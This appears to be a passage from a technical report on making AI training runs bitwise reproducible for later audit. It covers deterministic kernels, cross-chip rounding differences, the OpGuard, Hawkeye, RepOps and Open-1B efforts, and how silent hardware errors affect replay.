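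AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its Primus training software, lists five settings that the software's deterministic mode changes. The mode makes the communication library use a ring algorithm, turns off atomic additions in matrix multiplication, blocks nondeterministic kernels in another library, disables PyTorch's compiler and stops autotuning. Each change reduces speed, though the guide doesn't give figures. AMD recommends the mode for debugging and validation, not for production training, and leaves it off in its example scripts for mixture-of-experts models.

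The mode also does not cover some of the special kernels that Primus uses to train DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model. AMD ran a shortened version of the model twice, compared the losses, and found that two groups of these kernels broke reproducibility, both in the backward pass. The setup that repeated exactly used none of the special kernels, and its plain version of attention stores a score for every pair of tokens. For a sequence of 100,000 tokens, that is ten billion scores in each attention head, so the setup only works for short sequences.

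### What large developers have done

Zhou and colleagues recount that Google could already resume training from any checkpoint of PaLM (2022), a family of language models with up to 540 billion weights, and get bitwise identical results. To achieve this, Google's engineers had to tightly control the whole hardware and software stack.

The Chinese company Meituan did something similar with LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained the model on tens of thousands of accelerators in less than 30 days, with all computation and communication deterministic. Engineers could re-run any training step and get a bitwise identical loss. An identical loss is weaker evidence than identical weights, but it suggests that exact replay is feasible on far more chips than the small experiments used.

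Meituan had to rewrite several kernels to keep the run fast. Its new attention kernel ran at 95% of the speed of the nondeterministic version and 1.6 times as fast as the original deterministic one. Scatter-add, which adds many gradient contributions to scattered places in memory, was a bigger problem. The default deterministic version did all the additions in order on one processor, which made it up to 50 times slower. Meituan's version divides the work among all the processors and combines their results in stages, and it is as fast as the nondeterministic version.

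*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more ambitious design for models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, in which the same computation should give the same bits in pre-training, later training and text generation. This requires kernels that are batch-invariant as well as deterministic, meaning that the result for a token does not depend on its position in the batch. Determinism is enough for a replay of pre-training, because the replay uses the original batches. During text generation, however, the number of requests processed together can vary, and ordinary kernels may change their reduction order when the batch size changes.

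DeepSeek uses two kernels for attention during text generation. The main one assigns each sequence to a single processor, which fixes the order in which results are combined but can leave processors idle. For example, with 100 processors and 104 sequences, the first 100 sequences fill the GPU, and the last four would occupy only four processors. The other kernel splits each of these leftover sequences among several processors but combines their results in exactly the order the main kernel would have used.

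DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own library for matrix multiplication, because cuBLAS is not batch-invariant. The new library avoids split-K wherever possible, and DeepSeek reports that it is at least as fast as ordinary split-K in most major cases.

Three parts of training needed further changes to make them deterministic:

- In the backward pass of attention, each processor adds to its own block of memory instead of a shared total. A final sum then combines the blocks in a fixed order.
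- In the backward pass through the experts, processors on different GPUs used to compete for places in the same block of memory. The software now works out the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sending GPU a separate area.
- One small matrix multiplication produces only 24 numbers per token, which is too few to keep a GPU busy without split-K when the batch is small. The kernel writes out each partial sum separately, and another kernel adds them in a fixed order.

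DeepSeek calls the overhead of these kernels minimal, but its description of them includes no figure for a whole training step. The software also shortens the gradients for the experts to 16 bits before GPUs exchange them. It uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, so an exact replay has to repeat the same random choices.

### Finding the first difference with OpGuard

When a replay does not match, someone has to find out where it went wrong. By the time the loss visibly changes, the original error may be thousands of operations in the past. OpGuard compares two runs that should perform the same computation and looks for the first operation where they differ. Before it can do that, it has to remove harmless variation, which Zhou and colleagues control in five areas:

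- **Random choices and data order.** Both runs use the same seeds, dropout and batches.
- **Arithmetic inside libraries.** The software uses deterministic algorithms, a fixed workspace and the same number formats, with autotuning off.
- **Sums across GPUs.** The communication library always adds in the same order.
- **Saved state.** A run that starts from a checkpoint restores the whole training state.
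- **Division of layers among GPUs.** Splitting a layer across more GPUs changes the sums, so a simulation mode makes every GPU compute the whole layer.

The simulation mode is useful for comparing two new runs, but it would not recover the exact weights of a run that actually split its layers, because the simulation adds numbers in a different order.

OpGuard does not control custom kernels or thread timing. If a result still varies when everything else is controlled, Zhou and colleagues treat the variation as a sign of a bug.

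OpGuard first runs a few steps of each program to find operations that occur in both, such as attention blocks and normalization layers. It then repeats the runs in full and records a fingerprint of each operation's inputs and outputs. One program may merge operations or run them in a slightly different order, so OpGuard uses distinctive operations as landmarks to pair up the two logs. Finally, it goes through the pairs until it reaches a mismatch and compares the full data there to confirm it.

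OpGuard computes each 32-bit fingerprint by cutting the data into 32-bit words and combining them with XOR, which sets each bit of the fingerprint to 1 if an odd number of words have a 1 in that position. Changing any single bit of the data changes the fingerprint, and a random error has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of going unnoticed. But swapping two rows leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and two identical changes cancel out, which happened once in practice with a model that contained two identical tables. Zhou and colleagues accept these limitations because XOR is fast and the errors they look for rarely cancel. An auditor who suspects deliberate tampering would need a stronger hash, since it is easy to alter data without changing its XOR.

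ByteDance has used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. Engineers applied it to 20 production failures, and it led them to the faulty operation in every case. In the 11 cases with reliable records of the time saved, finding the cause by hand had taken between four hours and 14 days. The engineers estimated that it took 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. Outside ByteDance, OpGuard found the first difference in 8 of 10 reported bugs in open-source software.

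Exact comparison mattered to these results. When Zhou and colleagues turned off the controls on variation and ignored differences smaller than 0.001, OpGuard precisely located only 7 of the 20 faults.

Deterministic settings alone cannot guarantee a match, as one of the bugs shows. A model was training on about a thousand GPUs when its loss began to drift. The loss matched that of a correct run up to step 3,080, then differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. The cause was a race condition, an error that occurs only when threads run in an unlucky order. It had been present for seven years in a PyTorch kernel that updates the table of token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens). The same bug appeared in a later run at around step 1,535. A replay of either run might avoid the error and compute the correct weights, which would not match the original run's weights.

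Another failure came from the checkpoint, where two values had the same name. Loading it reset the optimizer's step counter to zero, and the resumed run diverged at once. A developer can catch a mistake like this by replaying a few steps from each new checkpoint while the original run is still going.

How much OpGuard slows training depends on how much it checks. Recording fingerprints for every operation makes training take 1.78 to 1.94 times as long. The default mode skips operations that engineers already trust, such as matrix multiplications, and makes training take 1.25 to 1.44 times as long. A third mode, used to find faulty hardware, checks only the data that passes between GPUs and adds about 1% to training time. These figures rise only slightly from 8 accelerators to 512.

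Zhou and colleagues argue that determinism across an entire training run is fragile when a company has several generations of GPU and keeps updating its drivers and libraries, because a single upgrade or new kernel can change the results. They therefore don't try to achieve it. Meituan and DeepSeek avoided part of this problem by writing deterministic kernels for their own runs. ByteDance's engineers work with several training frameworks and kinds of accelerator, so they control what they can and investigate the differences that remain.

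## Will a replay still match on other chips or after software updates?

An audit may come years after the training run, when the developer may have replaced the chips and the software will have gone through many versions. A run that repeated exactly on its original cluster can give different weights on the new chips or software. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same kind of GPU gave identical results, but the weights from different kinds drifted further apart as training went on.

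### How chips round differently

Most of the arithmetic in training a language model is matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's GPUs do in special units called tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds a group of the products in one go. It lines the products up with the largest one and cuts off any digits that fall too far below it. The size of the group and the number of digits kept depend on the chip. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out both for eleven GPUs. These are their figures for five of them, with results in 32-bit format:

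| Chip | 16-bit inputs: products added at once | 16-bit inputs: binary digits kept after the point | 8-bit inputs: products added at once | 8-bit inputs: binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported | not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported | not supported |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

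The tensor cores of the H100 and the newer B200 give the same results for 16-bit inputs but not for 8-bit ones. Results can differ even on a single H100, because it has two instructions for multiplying 8-bit matrices, and one of them converts the numbers to 16 bits first and adds the products in a different order.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example of a sum that comes out differently on two chips: 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The exact answer is 0.002. Next to a number as large as 65,504, 24 binary digits reach down to steps of about 0.00195, so each 0.001 disappears and the result is 0. With 25 digits the steps are half as large. Each 0.001 survives as about 0.00098, and the result is about 0.002. By this reasoning the A100 and L40S should give 0 and the H100 0.002. (Badash and colleagues report 0 for the L40S and 0.002 for the A100. That conflicts with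 their own finding that these two generations add in the same way, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

Chips also differ outside the tensor cores. Donaghy and colleagues had to deal with several such differences to make Open-1B's steps repeat on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors:

- **Fused multiply-add.** A chip can compute a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, or in two that round twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 if the chip rounds only at the end. If it rounds the product first, 1.5129 becomes 1.51 and the answer is 0. The compiler usually decides which method to use, and it decides differently for different chips.
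- **Numbers near zero.** Below a certain size, a number no longer fits the normal format, and the chip has to store it with fewer digits. NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep these numbers by default, but Apple GPUs replace them with zero.
- **Division.** An ordinary processor divides and rounds correctly. NVIDIA's software turns division by a whole number into multiplication by its reciprocal. With three digits, 8 ÷ 3 is 2.67, but 8 × 0.333 is 2.66. The two methods always agree only if the divisor is a power of two, and Open-1B averaged gradients over six machines.
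- **Random numbers.** The same seed gives a different sequence on each of the three kinds of chip.

### What the software vendors promise

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) states that "completely reproducible results are not guaranteed across PyTorch releases, individual commits, or different platforms." It adds that CPU and GPU results may differ even with identical seeds. PyTorch also has several interchangeable programs for attention and chooses among them while the model runs. These programs add numbers in different orders, so PyTorch does not guarantee that their outputs match bit for bit on the same inputs.

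NVIDIA makes narrower promises about its own libraries. The documentation for its matrix library, cuBLAS, is quoted by a user in the developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. It says that cuBLAS repeats its results within a given toolkit version on GPUs with "the same architecture and the same number of SMs" (the processors on the chip), but that "bit-wise reproducibility is not guaranteed across toolkit version". NVIDIA's *Odds and Ends*, a page about its neural-network library cuDNN, says that most routines in a given version repeat their results on the same architecture, and lists some that do not. NVIDIA also warns that the same matrix function may give different bits on different architectures.

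A software update can break a match between chips that nobody had guaranteed. In another forum thread, *Cufft shipped with CUDA 11 results on Ampere/Volta != Pascal*, a user describes Fourier transforms that gave identical results on Pascal and Volta GPUs under version 9.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Under version 11, the Volta results differed slightly from the Pascal results and instead matched those from the newer Ampere generation.

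Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using Nvidia's cuBLAS library. None gave the same result on all three chips. Some results matched on two of the chips, apparently because cuBLAS used the same kernel on both. Where results differed between two chips, 88% to 99% of the numbers in them were different, though by less than five millionths of the result's overall scale.

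Updates also fix errors that a faithful replay has to reproduce. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2* describes critical fixes for cuBLAS faults that could give incorrect results. If such a fault affected the original run, an auditor using the corrected library would compute better weights, but they wouldn't match the original ones. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0 Update 3* describes a harder case, in which cuBLAS could give wrong results when it ran at the same time as another kernel. If the wrong result depended on timing, even the old library might not reproduce it.

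The CUDA Toolkit's version number is no longer enough to identify the version of cuBLAS. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2* says that the company has released urgent cuBLAS fixes separately from the toolkit since March 9, 2026. A developer who wants to replay a run therefore has to record the exact cuBLAS version, and ideally keep a copy of the library file.

### Keeping the original software and machines

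The most direct way to make a replay match is to keep the hardware and software unchanged. *Determinism in Deep Learning* (Riach, 2019), a talk at an NVIDIA conference, lists what has to stay the same for a run to repeat bit for bit: the number of GPUs, their architecture, the driver, CUDA, cuDNN, the framework and the way the work is distributed.

A container preserves part of this list by packaging a program with its libraries, so PyTorch, cuBLAS and cuDNN keep their recorded versions on any machine that can run the container. But it does not include the chip, the chip's firmware or the network between machines, and it normally uses the host's GPU driver. The driver can affect the arithmetic because it compiles some GPU programs when they start. A developer also has to save the choices that software made during the run, such as the kernels an autotuner selected.

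Containers become less useful as they age. A new chip needs a driver, and usually libraries, newer than the container, so an old container may not run on it. Vendors also drop old chips from new drivers, and an old driver may not work with a current operating system. Srivastava and colleagues used CUDA 11.7 for their tests, and the toolkit has since reached version 13.4, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*. To be safe, the developer has to keep complete working machines, including the operating system and driver.

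The spare machines need the same model of chip as the original run, not just one from the same family. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores of the A30, a smaller relative of the A100, behave the same as the A100's. But the A30 has fewer processors, so cuBLAS might divide the sums differently, and its reproducibility guarantee does not cover replaying an A100 run on an A30.

A developer can rarely keep every machine from a run on thousands of GPUs. A few may be enough with a replay program like Open-1B's, which does each original GPU's share of the work in turn. The developer has to write and test that program while the full cluster still exists, because afterwards its output can be compared only with stored checkpoints.

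### Imitating the old chip

If the original chips are gone, software could imitate them. Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, which reproduces the tensor cores' matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA does not fully document how tensor cores add and round, so the team had to work this out by experiment.

For example, to find out how many digits a tensor core keeps, they made it add 1, −1 and a very small number, then shrank the small number until it vanished from the result. To find the order of addition, they checked which groups of products could cancel out without affecting the rest of the sum. On the A100's generation, the tensor core adds the first eight products to the running total, then adds the other eight to the result. On the H100, it adds all sixteen at once. Other tests showed both chips cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, and leave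 products in a raw form until the addition is finished.

Hawkeye covers three generations of NVIDIA chips (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper), two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. It matched the real hardware on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and also on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

This is strong evidence but not proof, because sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers can take about 10^77 different values, and random tests can miss rare cases. Khattak and Mikaitis wrote similar models in MATLAB for chips from the V100 to the B200. A user told them about one such case, in which their model gave different results from real GPUs when every product in a sum was extremely small. They corrected the model and added tests for that case.

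Speed is a bigger problem. Hawkeye takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Judging by the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one training step of Open-1B needs about 5 × 10^16 arithmetic operations, equivalent to nearly 400,000 such multiplications. Hawkeye would take about seven months to replay that step. Badash and colleagues suggest that a GPU version could be faster. For now, Hawkeye is better suited to checking a single disputed operation than to replaying a stretch of training.

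Hawkeye also leaves out attention, convolution and chips from other vendors, and it has not yet been built into a complete model. To imitate a real training step, an auditor would need to know how each original kernel divided its matrices among the tensor cores, which is hard to discover for closed libraries such as cuBLAS. But imitation requires no change to the original run, so it could work for models that developers have already trained, as long as the original kernels were deterministic.

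### Recording the close calls

Srivastava and colleagues take a different approach, which the developer has to build into the original run. The developer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds the output of each layer. Small differences between chips affect only the last digits, so rounding should remove them.

A replay usually matches, but not always. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers. If the developer's chip gets 2.4 and the auditor's gets 2.4001, both round to 2. But if the results are 2.4999 and 2.5001, the developer rounds down to 2 and the auditor rounds up to 3. To prevent this, the developer logs which way each result was rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

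The auditor must not copy the developer's rounding direction everywhere. If the developer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, the developer rounds down and the auditor rounds up, and both correctly arrive at 2. An auditor who copied the developer and rounded down would get 1. The log therefore records a direction only when the result is close to the halfway point, and otherwise contains a code for "ignore". The width of the band around the halfway point depends on the operation. Convolution results differ more between chips than normalization results do, so convolutions need a wider band.

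The researchers tested every pairing of three GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti, using 64-bit arithmetic rounded to 32 bits. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch on 50,000 small images, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly in every pairing when the log was used, but diverged with rounding alone. PyTorch's random-number function also gave inconsistent results for long inputs, so the researchers had to write their own version of dropout.

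The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, less than one in ten million. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, the two sides never disagreed, so the auditor needed no corrections. This did not reduce accuracy, but training took longer.

The developer cannot know in advance which decisions a future auditor's chip will need, so the log has an entry for every output. Each entry is one of three codes, and five entries fit in one byte because they have only 243 possible combinations. Packing the entries this way reduced the log for each training step from 456 MB to 105 MB for ResNet-50, and from 92 MB to 22 MB for GPT-2. Ordinary file compression reduced the logs further, to 96 MB and 20 MB, or to 91 MB and 18 MB with coarser rounding.

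For GPT-2, this is far less than a copy of the weights. For ResNet-50, the log for one step is about the size of a 32-bit copy of the weights (92 MB). Over the researchers' 100 passes through the images, the log would reach about 7.5 TB.

The log grows with the number of tokens in each step, so it suits large runs badly. The GPT-2 steps had only 512 tokens each and produced about 35 KB of log per token. Most of Open-1B's steps had 4.7 million tokens. At the same rate, each step would need about 166 GB of log, ten times the size of Open-1B's full training state, so saving the full state after every step would take less storage. The actual log would probably be even larger, since a larger model produces more outputs per token. The log might shrink a great deal if the developer could predict which decisions will matter, which Srivastava and colleagues name as the next problem to solve.

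They report that training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Those figures come from tests on small models at 32-bit precision, which did not cover training on several GPUs. Large language models usually train in 16 or 8 bits, and computing with more digits would give up much of the tensor cores' speed. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) raise this objection and a more basic one, that nothing guarantees the differences between chips will always stay within the extra digits.

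A dishonest developer could abuse the log to a limited extent. If the developer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can choose between two results at each close call, and both would pass. Twenty close calls allow about a million possible models. All of them come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues doubt that the developer could plant a backdoor of its choice this way, but they leave the question open.

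### Using one order of operations on every chip

The remaining remedy is to make every chip do the same operations in the same order, so no differences arise. Arun and colleagues built the RepOps library to do this at Gensyn, a company that develops a network for sharing computing power.

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip compute different sums in parallel, in any order, but adds the terms within each sum one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines. Where chips' capabilities differ, RepOps matches the least capable one. For example, Apple GPUs replace very small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors do the same. It always uses separate multiply and add instructions, and it replaces division in averages with multiplication by a stored reciprocal.

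Cooper and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of California, Merced, provide independent evidence that fixing the order works. Their kernels, which avoid tensor cores and autotuning, gave identical bits on the A100, the L40S and the H100 for the seven multiplications where cuBLAS results had differed. Autotuning had to be off because, when the researchers tested an autotuner, it chose the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine matrix sizes. The kernels are for text generation and cover only the linear layers, so they could not replay a training run. They also use fused multiply-add, which RepOps avoids. Either choice works if everyone makes the same one, but the two libraries' results would not match, so the training record has to name the library as well as the method.

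NVIDIA now offers a similar guarantee for summing a list of numbers. A setting in its CCCL library groups the numbers by size before adding them, which makes the result identical on different GPUs. On an H200, summing a long list this way takes 20% to 30% longer. The setting does not cover other operations, such as matrix multiplication.

The early tests of RepOps used 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. RepOps took 67% longer than PyTorch to train a Llama model with a billion weights on an A100, and 374% longer on a T4, an older chip with less memory. DistilBERT, a much smaller model, took 312% longer even on the A100, because small matrices leave much of a GPU idle if it has to add each sum in order. RepOps did not yet support training on many GPUs.

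### Open-1B, the largest test so far

Gensyn did that work for Open-1B, which is the fullest test yet of replay across different chips. The model has 1.61 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s, in 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, and published hashes for every step and a full-state checkpoint for every 100th step. Donaghy and colleagues also released their replay program, which runs on a single consumer device, such as a gaming GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

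Fixing the order within each chip was not enough, because the cluster also had to add up gradients from 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues first tried to match the results of NVIDIA's communication library with an ordinary sum on one device, but the two agreed only to about one part in 100 billion. They then replaced the library's method with one that moves all the numbers to the right GPU, without doing any arithmetic, before adding them in a fixed order.

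The cluster adds the partial sums from its six machines in pairs, as ((a + b) + (c + d)) + (e + f). The replay program combines two partial sums as soon as both are ready and moves the others to disk, so only the two it is adding have to be in memory. This lets a single device repeat the work of 48 GPUs without needing their combined memory.

A single device replaying a step needs the combined time of all the devices it replaces. At the speed RepOps reached on one machine with eight GPUs, a typical step would take a single H100 about 15 minutes. The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so regenerating a state halfway between two of them would take about 12 hours, and the worst case would take just over a day. Replaying the whole run would take about 2.4 years. A consumer device would usually be slower. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check different steps.

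The original training was much slower than usual as well. This table compares it with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model. Speeds are in thousands of tokens per second, and each machine has eight H100s:

| Machines | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | Slowdown, 16-bit | Slowdown, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 12.2 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 11.4 times | 6.5 times |
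| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 10.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 8.8 times | 5.2 times |

The slowdown in 16-bit arithmetic is far greater than the 67% that Arun and colleagues measured in 32-bit. This is probably because PyTorch runs much faster in 16-bit, where it can use tensor cores. Tensor cores give different sums on different generations of chip, so a library whose results must match on every chip cannot simply use them too.

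Adding whole numbers avoids this problem, as it does in Achanta's attention kernel. A 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 100,000 products of 8-bit integers. Open-1B could therefore use tensor cores for most of its matrix multiplications, which made it about 1.8 times as fast as the 16-bit version of RepOps. With the lower precision, however, the model's final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit run on the same data. The 8-bit format also made training unstable at first, and Donaghy and colleagues had to change how the model scales its weights.

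The six machines were connected by a slow network, which helped narrow the speed gap between PyTorch and 8-bit RepOps. The network used ordinary sockets, without the feature that lets GPUs exchange data directly. With six times as many GPUs, PyTorch reached 66% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, while 8-bit RepOps reached 86% because it spent much more of its time computing. On a faster network, PyTorch would lose less speed, and the gap would probably stay closer to 6.8 times.

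Using its own communication code, RepOps took 2.8 seconds to add up one block of gradients across six machines, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's library. The difference was much smaller on two or four machines, because adding in pairs works best when the number of machines is a power of two.

The table also leaves out the time spent on hashing, about 6 seconds per step. The program copied the training state from the GPUs to the main processor and computed the hashes there, which took 21% of the time on six machines. Hashing lowers the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The run is repeatable without the hashes, but an auditor could then compare results only at the stored checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues plan to compute the hashes on the GPUs instead, which they expect to remove nearly all of the extra time.

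Gensyn has a commercial interest in these results because its network depends on customers trusting work done on strangers' machines, and exact replay can check that work. Donaghy and colleagues released the training code, data and replay program, but they describe RepOps as proprietary. If RepOps has a bug, every device that uses it may reproduce the same wrong result, and outsiders would find the bug harder to notice without the source code. An auditor in ten years would also need Gensyn, or someone with its permission, to adapt RepOps to new chips. Microsoft's RepDL, an earlier open-source library that also fixes the order of operations, might avoid that dependence, but Arun and colleagues had to go beyond it to support models such as Llama.

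## What if the hardware made an error during the original run?

The methods so far assume that the original machines did their arithmetic correctly. Suppose that one chip got a multiplication wrong at step 437 of the toy run. The wrong number went into the gradient, the gradient changed the weights, and training continued from those weights. An auditor who replays the stretch on chips that work correctly will compute step 437 correctly and end up with different weights from the original run's. The log doesn't help, because it records the computation the developer intended, not errors that nobody noticed.

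Faulty hardware can give a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Chips' error-correcting codes protect stored numbers but not the calculations themselves. In *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023) describe a case at Adept, an AI company, where a large training run kept failing with an invalid number. They made training deterministic and restarted it several times. The runs matched exactly until the invalid number appeared, at a different step each time. Then one run produced no invalid number, but its loss differed slightly from that of all the others.

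### How common are these errors?

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, says the engineers expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta (2025) gives a rate of about one fault per thousand devices.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of hardware errors during training. ByteDance ran a detection system called AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of its own training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days. Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss.

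Counts based on visible failures are probably far too low, because they leave out every error that didn't stop the run. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, as Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. That is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

At ByteDance's average incident rate, Open-1B's 34,000 GPU-hours had about a 2% chance of an incident, while a month on 20,000 GPUs would have about seven incidents. This problem was unlikely in the small runs that researchers have replayed exactly, but operators of a large run should expect it.

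### Why the faulty chip rarely repeats its error

Replaying a run on the original faulty chip seldom recovers the historical weights, because most faults are intermittent. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. The errors also varied. One multiplication should have given about −8.6 × 10^20, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign, and sometimes infinity.

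*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs from one checkpoint on the same ByteDance cluster. Six had sudden loss spikes, at different steps. Across the defective GPUs studied, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from 0.000001% to 100%. Monitoring can also hide a fault. Two GPUs made fewer errors when the researchers added heavy monitoring, probably because it changed the timing of the computation.

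Developers can't remove all such chips beforehand. The manufacturer's tests, which take hours, caught only two of eight faulty machines in Lei and colleagues' trial. Chips also wear out. Of the faults Zheng and colleagues tracked, a quarter appeared in testing before deployment and 40% appeared about a year after deployment.

### How developers use replay to find faulty chips

In 2023, Google was already using deterministic replay to isolate wrong computations, along with scanners that tested idle and standby machines. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that finding the faulty machine on earlier large runs could still take many hours, and engineers then had to roll back and replay many steps that might be corrupt. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those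 repeats, or about one step in 6,700 overall, revealed a real hardware error.

AEGIS has two main methods for finding errors that don't show up in the usual measurements. The first uses the fact that training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass. With deterministic kernels, the original and recomputed results should be bitwise identical, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints. This caught 12 of the 18 incidents.

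The second method checks a matrix multiplication by calculating the sum of the result in two ways. Suppose the row (2, 3) multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The result is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. Adding up each row of the matrix first gives 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If the two totals differ by more than rounding would normally explain, AEGIS repeats the calculation, usually while the GPU is waiting for data. It checks only a sample of the multiplications, which keeps the performance loss to 0.86%. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover.

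SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built, starts work when engineers see something suspicious, such as a loss spike. It reloads a recent checkpoint and replays the exact workload and data:

1. It divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same batches. Healthy halves produce identical results, so SDCHunter compares hashes of the data that passes between stages of the model. This takes fewer than 100 steps and shows which group of machines is at fault. Engineers remove that group and resume training.
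2. It replays the problem step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, compares all the intermediate results, and traces the first difference to a single chip.

ByteDance has used SDCHunter alongside OpGuard to deal with 40 incidents, and it now finds the faulty chip in under an hour instead of days. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter's deterministic settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

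The weak point is detecting hardware errors. In tests with artificial errors, watching the loss caught only 16% of them, on average 127 steps late. By then a developer may have saved a checkpoint that already contains the error's effects.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues measured how real hardware faults affect a model. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. The healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

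To measure the error in a single step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. The error in the gradient peaked at 5.1% of the gradient's size on the worst machine and stayed below 2% on 12 of the 15 machines.

Ma and colleagues then let the errors build up. The pre-training loss stayed nearly identical on all the machines, but the faulty machines' weights drifted away from those of their healthy partners. One faulty machine matched its partner exactly for 450 steps before it began to drift. On most machines the weights drifted at about the same rate, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that further training then widens the gap.

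Fine-tuning gave more varied results. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the healthy machine's model scored 91%, and most of the faulty machines' models scored within about a point of that. On one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of training and the final model scored zero. On a set of mathematics questions, 11 of the faulty machines produced models that had roughly normal scores but disagreed with the healthy machine's model on 32% to 42% of the answers. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57% of the answers.

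These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on a large run, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine, whereas in a large run the faulty machine would be one among thousands. On the other hand, all 15 machines had failed standard tests, so the sample leaves out faults that such tests miss.

Experiments with artificial errors support the finding about weights. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits while training a small language model. When they tested each matrix-multiplication kernel separately, the weights differed from those of an error-free run every time, often with no clear change in the loss. Errors in the backward pass did the most damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some errors in the forward pass also have lasting effects, especially those in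 the part of attention that computes queries and keys.

### An error in the middle of an interval

In the toy run, the developer has full states from steps 400 and 500, and the chip's error comes at step 437. Suppose the developer also recorded a hash of the training state after every step. (A later section explains how to stop anyone from changing these hashes afterwards.) When the auditor replays from step 400, the hashes match up to step 436 and differ at step 437. Without the hashes, the auditor would know only that the error was somewhere in those 100 steps.

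All the later hashes in the interval differ too, because two sets of weights that have diverged are extremely unlikely to become identical again. When a trainer and an auditor have both run the same steps, Srivastava and colleagues use this to find the first mismatch by binary search.

How many states the auditor loses depends on when the developer noticed the error:

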